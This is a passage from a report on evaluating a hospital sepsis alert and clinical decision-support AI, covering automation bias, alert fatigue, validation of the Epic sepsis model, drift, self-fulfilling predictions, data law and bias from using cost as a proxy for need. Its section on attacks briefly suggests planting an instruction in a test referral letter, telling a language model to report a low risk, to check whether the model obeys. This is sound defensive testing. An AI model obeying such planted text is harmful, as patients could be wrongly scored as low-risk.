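*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside newer ones. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, including cancers that the AI had missed, with and without AI prompts. A third team gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and let them consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult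 the model, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the physicians' scores.

The last row of the table covers 457 US hospital clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure using a deliberately biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that explanations from the model did not significantly reduce the harm to their accuracy.

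| Participants | Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct suggestion, then wrong one | Correct grades | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct suggestion, then wrong one | Correct grades | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast-screening readers | No AI, then AI that missed the cancer | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI-trained physicians (two groups) | Sound advice, then flawed advice | Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
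| Hospital clinicians | No AI, then biased AI | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% |

The fall among the AI-trained physicians is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the other three were unaffected, the fall in the flawed cases averaged about 23 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

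All these figures probably overstate what happens in practice. Nearly a third of the test suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, far more than in systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The weakness is also not specific to computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

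Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against blind copying, although the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

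Trials have found benefits too. A Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and a 44% lower reading workload with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that support works best where the clinician can check it easily, for instance by looking again at the marked spot on an image, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. A sepsis alert is harder to check because no single bedside sign confirms or excludes sepsis.

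Clinicians can also be wrong to reject the system's advice. In the GPT-4 study from the first section, doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Oversight can therefore lead to worse decisions when the software is more accurate than the clinician. That was not true of the first Epic sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

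The result on missed cancers matters most for the invented hospital, because readers did worse when the software flagged nothing. The alert finds 162 patients a year whom doctors are not already treating. If staff became less vigilant and their own detection rate among the 938 unflagged patients fell by 17 percentage points, they would miss about 160 more, which would cancel the gain. The breast-screening readers' detection rate fell by 32 points. That laboratory result may not carry over to a ward, but the hospital can't assume that staff will be as vigilant when no alert appears.

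### Ignored alerts

Ward staff may also stop responding to the software altogether. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later examined 157,483 medication alerts in US outpatient care and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers assessed a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate.

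Clinicians become less likely to accept alerts as the alerts multiply or repeat. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that acceptance of reminders dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. A sepsis alert that fires every hour for a patient the doctor has already examined would probably have a similar effect, so the hospital should ask the vendor whether the system can suppress repeats.

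Clinicians will respond to a sepsis alert when enough of its alerts turn out to be right, as Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) showed in a two-year study of an alert called TREWS at five US hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than the rest. The study was not randomised, so faster confirmation may partly reflect more obvious illness, even though the researchers adjusted for severity.

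### Skills after the software arrives

Clinicians who rely on software may get worse at working without it. Sánchez searched up to August 2026 and found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

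The drop may not be due to lost skill, however. In the later period the centres also performed colonoscopies with AI, and the total rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier. Patients may also have differed, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The apparent loss is also smaller than the gain of 9 to 14 points that randomised trials found with the software switched on. An endoscopist who always has the software might therefore do better overall, but the lost skill would be a danger on days when the software fails.

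Evidence that clinicians who use AI support keep their skills is just as limited. The Swedish screening trial is encouraging, but it tested readers while they had AI support, so its results can't show how well those readers would perform without it.

The hospital can monitor this without hiding any alerts. The three-month silent run proposed earlier would show how long staff take to recognise sepsis in patients whom the software does not flag. If that time is longer a year after the alert goes live, staff are either losing skill or being falsely reassured when the software does not flag a patient. In either case, the hospital should enforce the routine checks and give staff practice in recognising sepsis without the score.

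### What shapes clinicians' reliance

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies, most of them based on interviews, and groups the influences on trust under eight themes: transparency, training, usability, reliability, validation, ethics, human-centred design and control over the tool. Clinicians trusted a system more if they had watched it work over time, if colleagues recommended it or if a randomised trial supported it. They trusted it less if they could not see how it reached a recommendation, if it disrupted their work or if they feared legal liability.

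In an earlier study, also among the 27, Henry's team interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses about TREWS. These clinicians valued experience with the system, colleagues' opinions, knowing how the developers had built and validated it, and being able to customise it and ask questions about its design. In another of the studies, 24 intensive care clinicians considered the developers' credibility when judging a tool that recommends sepsis treatments.

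Several of these influences could raise trust in a bad alert as easily as in a good one. Tun and colleagues mostly recommend ways to build trust, such as peer-led workshops. The hospital should want staff to trust the alert where its own figures are good and doubt it where they are poor. A notice in each ward office with last month's counts of correct, false and missed alerts would help more than a champion for the product.

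### Checks on the ward

The hospital should first check that staff have time to review alerts. At 3,850 a year, about eleven alerts arrive each day, and at ten minutes each they take nearly two hours of nursing time across the hospital. That is manageable on average, but alerts will cluster on winter nights, when one doctor covers several wards. The silent run can show how many alerts would have arrived on each shift and who was on duty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so recent vital signs and blood results should appear beside the score. After launch, the logs will show how long staff take to dismiss each alert. If a nurse dismisses an alert after three seconds, usually nobody has reviewed it, unless the nurse had just left the bedside.

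Staff find it hard to overrule the system at night, even when policy allows it. The hospital can ask junior doctors and night nurses whether they have dismissed an alert in the past month and what happened afterwards. It should also try out the screen, because if accepting an alert takes one click and dismissing it requires a written reason, the design pushes tired staff towards acceptance. Requiring one short reason for either choice would be fairer, and it would document what the doctor considered besides the score. Staff will also ask who is liable after an override, so the hospital needs an answer before launch.

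Training should assume little prior knowledge of AI. In a Romanian survey of 287 dental, legal and healthcare professionals and patient representatives, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, found that 25.2% had attended any course or conference on AI, though the sample was not random. The invented hospital's course should use its own cases from the silent run, including patients the software missed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI-literacy training. But the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice, so the routine checks must continue however well the course works.

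Some experts also advise clinicians to form their own view before they see the system's, but in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians the order made little difference. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. For the sepsis alert, nurses could record any concern during the four-hourly check before opening the score, which would add almost no work.

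Override rates are easy to collect but easy to misread. At a positive predictive value of 12%, staff who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 88% of them. A manager who set a target override rate of 50% would be pushing doctors to treat patients who do not have sepsis. The rate also doesn't show whether staff dismissed the right alerts. Staff who dismissed exactly the 3,388 false alerts would have an override rate of 88%. Staff who dismissed 88% of alerts at random would have the same rate, but they would dismiss the alerts for about 407 of the 462 flagged patients with sepsis.

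To tell the two apart, the sepsis nurse can review the records of 50 dismissed alerts each month. About six of those patients will turn out to have had sepsis if staff are dismissing alerts at random, and hardly any if staff are judging well. She should also review some accepted alerts to see whether the doctor examined the patient before ordering antibiotics. The hospital should report the results by ward, not by named nurse, because a nurse who knows that managers count her overrides can lower the number by calling the doctor for every alert, which would be recorded as excellent compliance.

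## Testing accuracy, robustness and unintended effects

Nurses and doctors can catch some of the sepsis alert's errors, but they can't make up for software that is wrong most of the time. The vendor will quote accuracy figures from other hospitals, often for patients treated years ago. The invented hospital has to find out whether those figures hold on its own wards, now and next winter, and whether acting on the alerts helps patients.

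### What the expert group and the AI Act require

The High-Level Expert Group on AI links technical robustness to dependability (people can justifiably trust the service) and resilience (the system copes with change). ALTAI's questions under this heading cover accuracy, reliability, safety, security and fallback plans. They include whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it, and how the organisation will decide whether an altered system needs a new review.

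In a footnote, the group warns that plain accuracy may be the wrong measure. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, a program that never sounded an alert would classify 93% of patients correctly. The first Epic model at its standard setting would classify only about 80% correctly, even though the other program would detect no cases of sepsis.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, official online text) adds legal duties for high-risk systems. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, which gives the hospital a figure to write into the contract. But the article sets no minimum. A vendor that declared a sensitivity of 33% would have met the duty to declare it, though whether 33%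 is appropriate would still be open to dispute. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The rule does not cover a sepsis model with fixed weights, even though the model's alerts change what doctors do and therefore the records the vendor will use to build the next version.

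### The first Epic model at Michigan

The 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value assumed for the hospital come from a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The study was an external validation, which tests a model on patients from a different place or time than those the developer used. Epic had built the model on records from three other health care organisations.

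The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the software had calculated a score every 15 minutes. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the records met a US surveillance definition, or if diagnosis codes for sepsis appeared together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. A score of six or more counted as an alert. The published figures give these counts:

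| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

With these rates, the invented hospital would still have 462 correct alerts and 938 missed patients a year, but 3,624 alerts in total. This is a better estimate than the earlier 3,850, which came from rounding the positive predictive value to 12%.

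The software helped fewer patients than the 843 it correctly flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. In the invented hospital, that would be about 100 patients a year, or one useful alert in every 36, compared with the 162 patients assumed in the earlier example.

Epic and the researchers disagreed about what to count as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Billing codes are a poor standard for testing an early warning tool, because hospitals assign them for payment and they do not show when the illness began.

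### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill could come from the doctor's judgment. Researchers call this label leakage because the input data partly reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, compared a sepsis prediction model's performance on the same patients at three different cut-off times for its predictions. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

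| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians first ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When clinicians had not yet acted, the flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than patients picked at random. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

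The strictest cut-off slightly underrates the software, because a lactate test shows only that someone is worried, and an alert that arrives after the test but before the antibiotics could still speed up treatment. When Kamran and colleagues used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the area under the curve was 0.55, still close to chance. The hospital should therefore ask any vendor for accuracy figures that exclude predictions made after treatment began.

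### What the second version changed

The first model performed differently at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a warning system.

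Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, made up of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, and Epic can tune it on each hospital's past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the researchers ran the old version silently beside the new one at four US health systems, and the new one did better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90.

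To compare the sites, the researchers chose the alert setting at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%. Applying their specificities to the invented hospital shows how much the result depends on the site:

| Rates taken from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts a year | False alerts a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, Michigan | 33% | 83% | 462 | 3,162 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 60% | 83% | 840 | 3,162 |
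| Version 2, MetroHealth in Cleveland | 60% | 96% | 840 | 744 |

The invented hospital should expect results closer to those in the Michigan row. MetroHealth's figures include many emergency patients who went home within hours, and sepsis is easier to tell from a sprained ankle than from the other illnesses on a medical ward.

The threshold score for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold, the same software would have missed more cases. The second version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out.

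In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital that reads about the new results should check which version its vendor offers.

### Different patients, drift and shortcuts

A model learns patterns from one set of records, and those patterns can differ elsewhere. For example, patients on chemotherapy often have abnormal white cell counts for reasons unrelated to infection, so a model from a hospital with few cancer patients may score them wrongly. Equipment matters too, because the new laboratory analyser in the earlier example could raise every patient's score just by reading lactate slightly higher than the old one.

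The hospital can test robustness before launch by altering copies of 200 old records. It could remove the white cell count, delay the blood results by four hours or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit, then check how the scores change. A robust system should reject an impossible temperature and flag a missing result. If it instead gives a low score without a warning, that score could falsely reassure the nurse.

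Drift is a change in the patients, the treatment or the records after launch that makes a model less accurate. Wong and colleagues counted alerts from Epic's model at 24 US hospitals as the first COVID-19 patients arrived in spring 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because the remaining patients were sicker, but the nurses had to answer all of them.

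Models can also learn shortcuts, features that correlate with the diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The networks could identify the hospital system an image came from almost perfectly, which was a useful clue because pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another. In three of five comparisons, they did worse on images from outside hospitals. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works there.

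### Predictions that change treatment

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

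*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that people find credible enough to act on, when their action brings about the predicted result. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that helps to decide which patients with lung failure should receive ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In this example, doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant.

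Suppose a hospital gives ECMO to 200 patients, half of whom have had a transplant. Eight of the 100 transplant patients survive, as do 50 of the other 100. The hospital then adopts a model that correctly predicts 8% survival for transplant patients, and doctors stop offering them ECMO. Of the next 100 transplant patients, only two survive.

Six patients have died because of the model, but its measured performance, the area under the curve, rises from 0.75 to 0.81 because survivors are now even rarer in the group it marked as hopeless. If ECMO later improved so that 25 of every 100 transplant patients could survive with it, the hospital would still record only two survivors per 100.

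Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe mathematically when using a model harms a group of patients without reducing the model's ability to rank patients by risk. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill. The researchers also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions, because acting on its predictions has changed nothing.

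In the ECMO example, the model predicted 92% mortality and 98% of patients died, a gap that a careful analyst would notice. Retraining the model on the new data, the obvious fix, would lower predicted survival from 8% to 2% and make doctors even less likely to offer treatment.

A sepsis alert leads to more treatment, so the danger to patients is smaller, but successful treatment distorts the accuracy figures in two ways. If early antibiotics stop 60 flagged patients from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, those 60 alerts count as false in the records, and measured sensitivity falls from 33% to 30%.

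The opposite error is also possible. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis. Under the definition used to test Epic's second version, those orders count as suspected infection, so the patient is counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers acknowledged this risk but found that sepsis rates at their sites had not changed after the launch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

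Correcting the first error requires a comparison group whose alerts nobody sees, as in the Copenhagen trial. A doctor who reviews charts without knowing whether the alert fired can correct the second.

### Attacks on the system

Article 15 lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) simulated such tampering on models that identify Parkinson's disease from the data of 1,084 people. Their better model's accuracy, originally 85%, fell by 20%, and the gaps between demographic groups widened.

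An attacker would need access to the training data to do this, so the vendor is usually responsible for preventing it. But when a vendor tunes a model on the hospital's records, those records become training data, and the hospital should control who can edit them. If the software includes a language model that reads referral letters, the hospital should also put an instruction in a test letter, such as one to report a low risk, and check whether the model follows it.

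An ordinary cyberattack that takes down the whole record system, including the alert, is more likely. The tested paper fallback covers such an outage. Another ALTAI question is how long the vendor will supply security updates, which should be at least as long as the contract lasts.

### From old records to randomised trials

| Stage | What happens | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective test | The model scores old records, ideally from other hospitals | Whether the data arrive in time on a live ward |
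| Silent trial | The model scores current patients and nobody sees the result | How staff will respond |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, wards or shifts get the alert | Whether the effect lasts and carries over to other hospitals |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks the alert in routine use | What would have happened without it |

Silent trials catch errors that retrospective tests miss. A retrospective test might treat a blood result as available when the nurse drew the sample, although the result reaches the ward two hours later. The alert would then come two hours earlier in the test than it could on the ward.

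Very few systems have reached the later stages. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases up to May 2026 for studies that compared AI in live use with usual care. They found nine, from the United States, Taiwan and Thailand, and only six were randomised trials.

The systems changed care. A randomised trial of 598 patients with sepsis in a US emergency department tested an alert that also notified a pharmacist. With the alert, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and patients spent 24.1 rather than 22.5 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In Thailand, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% when they had a conventional one.

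The evidence that fewer patients die is weaker. Four of the nine studies reported lower mortality, and three of those were not randomised. The best known study evaluated TREWS, the alert at five US hospitals described earlier. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, but this comparison was not randomised, and Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious. Another study compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert called COMPOSER. Sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, but the study did not compare the departments with other hospitals over the same period.

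Only one randomised trial showed a reduction in deaths, and it did not concern sepsis. In Taiwan, software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients and, in the alert group, warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the software marked as high-risk, as expected if the alerts caused it.

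This evidence gives the invented hospital reasonable grounds to expect faster antibiotics, but much weaker grounds to expect fewer deaths. Its wards also differ from the settings studied, since both randomised sepsis trials took place in emergency departments and none of the nine studies came from Europe.

COMPOSER also shows how much alert design matters. It gives no score when a patient's data look unlike its training data, and it produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses dismissed fewer than 6% of the alerts without acknowledging them. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when nurses had indicated that they would notify the doctor immediately.

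### What simulated cases can show

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

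These are large differences, and the format is much closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to find out next. Its results on the emergency cases also show that it excels at more than rare diseases.

A simulated patient answers every question, and a simulated laboratory doesn't lose samples. Published cases also have a diagnosis that somebody eventually established, so testing on them can't measure how often the system would order tests for someone who needed none. A generalist faced with one of these cases in a real hospital would ask a specialist. The test also compares the system with doctors, whereas doctors in a hospital would use the system, and earlier experiments show that doctors using such software can do worse than the software alone.

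Strong results in simulation justify a silent trial on real patients but do not replace it. They are also weak evidence about the sepsis alert, because MAI-DxO is used when a doctor already has a patient to diagnose, while the alert has to identify patients nobody is worried about.

### When to switch the alert off

None of the nine studies reported a monitoring plan fixed in advance, although the COMPOSER team described a data-quality dashboard and a performance review every two weeks. The hypothetical hospital should write down its limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the software.

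The limits have to allow for chance. The hospital sees about 117 patients with sepsis a month, so if the true sensitivity is 33%, the measured figure could easily fall between 25% and 42% in any month. Over a quarter, with 350 patients, the range narrows to between 28% and 38%. Sensitivity is therefore better measured quarterly. Counting alerts requires no diagnosis, so it can reveal a broken data feed within a day.

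| Measure | Expected | Investigate | Switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 10 a day, 70 a week | Under 45 or over 100 in a week | None for 24 hours: treat as a breakdown |
| Sensitivity, per quarter | 33% | Under 28% | Under 25% |
| Positive predictive value, per quarter | 13% | Under 10% | Under 8% |
| Flagged patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, per quarter | 25 | Under 15 | Under 10 |
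| Time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis but no alert | As in the silent run | Longer in one quarter than chance explains | Longer in two quarters running |

If the true sensitivity is still 33%, the quarterly figure would fall below 25% by chance less than once in a thousand quarters. If the true sensitivity has dropped to 20%, the figure would fall below that limit in almost every quarter. The hospital should replace the expected values with those from its own silent run, and set stricter limits for a better model.

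The fourth row matters most because it counts the patients who might gain from the software. At ten minutes an alert, the nurses spend about 150 hours a quarter, or six hours for each of the 25 patients. With only ten such patients, they would spend 15 hours on each and would probably do more good by checking patients themselves. The number of patients can also fall for a good reason, such as staff recognising sepsis faster on their own, but then the hospital no longer needs the alert.

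The averages in this table can hide poor accuracy in one group of patients, so each group needs separate tests. The limits apply only to the version the hospital tested. When the vendor changes the model, or the laboratory changes an analyser that supplies its data, the new combination should run beside the old one for several weeks before nurses see its alerts.

The alert must be easier to switch off than to switch back on. The senior nurse in charge of the hospital at night should be able to stop it without asking anyone, and the wards then go back to the paper score and the four-hourly checks. Only the medical director can restart it, after the team has found the cause of the problem and the figures are back within the limits in a silent run.

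## Checking the data and fairness between patient groups

The hospital needs data on its patients' characteristics, sometimes including sensitive ones such as ethnicity, to test the sepsis alert separately for each patient group. It therefore has to establish which data it may use before testing for fairness.

### What the expert group asks about data and fairness

The self-assessment list of the High-Level Expert Group on AI has questions on privacy and data governance, including whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment, involved its data protection officer early, logged access to the data and collected no more than it needs. Data quality also affects fairness. If doctors order lactate tests less often for one group, the software has less information about those patients and may score them too low.

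The expert group wants organisations to consider several definitions of fairness before choosing one, measure fairness by that definition, and tell people where to report a system that works badly for some groups. The same requirement covers accessibility, which concerns staff as well as patients. About one man in twelve is colour-blind, so some nurses and doctors will have trouble reading a ward screen that distinguishes high from low scores only by red and green.

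### The legal basis for using patients' records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The hospital also needs one of the general legal bases that every use of personal data requires, which for a public hospital is usually its public task. The exception depends on what the hospital is doing:

| Use of the records | Likely exception | Main caution |
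| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the alert on current inpatients | Diagnosis and care by staff under professional secrecy | Only staff who need the score should see it |
| Tuning the model on the hospital's old records | Management of health services, or national research rules | The vendor may act only on the hospital's instructions |
| Improving the product the vendor sells elsewhere | Explicit consent, or national research rules | The vendor becomes legally responsible in its own right |
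| Testing for bias by ethnicity | Article 4a of the AI Act | Strict safeguards |

Member states can add their own conditions for health data, so the answers differ between countries. Consent is a poor basis for running the alert, because patients with sepsis are often too ill to give it. If the hospital relies on its public task instead, patients can still object, which fits the earlier proposal to tell them about the software on admission.

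The third use needs the most attention in the contract, because a vendor that keeps the records to improve its general product is using them for a purpose unrelated to those patients' care. Replacing names with codes doesn't solve this, because the hospital can still link the codes to patients. The trained model can also leak information. A regression with a few dozen weights reveals practically nothing about any one patient, but a language model trained on ward notes may reproduce passages from them.

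The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. An alert that scores 20,000 inpatients a year qualifies. The hospital has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to patients and how it will address those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, ask patients or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains, the hospital has to consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

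The assessment is a good opportunity to ask whether the software needs each data field. Suppose it reads 60 fields, including postcode and marital status. The hospital can ask the vendor to repeat the silent run without those two, and if accuracy does not change, the software does not need them. The assessment should also cover nurses, because the log of their response times contains personal data about employees.

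### What the European Health Data Space changes

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give developers another way to obtain records. From March 2029, for most kinds of data, a developer can apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms for medical devices and AI systems. Hospitals will have to supply the data. The developer will analyse them in a secure computing environment and can take out only anonymous results. The regulation bans some uses, such as advertising, and patients can opt out of having their data used this way without giving a reason.

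This means extra work for the invented hospital as a supplier of data, but a vendor could test its alert on patients from several countries, including groups too small to study in one hospital. The opt-out could undermine this benefit. If people in a minority that distrusts the authorities opt out more often, the data will be weakest for the patients for whom the vendor most needs to check the software. The hospital can't wait until 2029 for such tests, so it should ask the vendor for results by patient group now.

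### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing support and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They used the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

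The software did not use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

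The software's developers wanted to find patients with the greatest needs, but trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had poorer access to care and less reason to trust it. The software therefore gave them lower scores than their illnesses warranted.

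A standard accuracy check would not have revealed this, because the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a well-measured stand-in for need, even though it cannot represent need fairly when access to care is unequal.

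Obermeyer's team then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but finding them was only part of the programme's purpose.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band. Having a doctor make the final decision is therefore weak protection against a biased score, at least when the doctor sees only patients the software refers.

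A count of recorded conditions is also a stand-in for health, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. This would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap was probably larger.

A sepsis model can have the same fault. The definition of sepsis used to test Epic's second version relies on doctors' orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in patients who do not speak the local language, those patients will be recorded as not having it. The model will learn to give them low scores, which will improve its measured accuracy. Adding more inputs may not help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the real one, an extra input can improve prediction of the stand-in while worsening prediction of the real outcome.

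To check for this fault, two doctors could read the notes of 200 patients who died or unexpectedly went to intensive care without a sepsis diagnosis. If missed sepsis is much more common in one group, the records are a biased standard. Statistical methods may also help when data are scarce. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the care-management case and identified the biased cost outcome from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

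### Errors in the measurement itself

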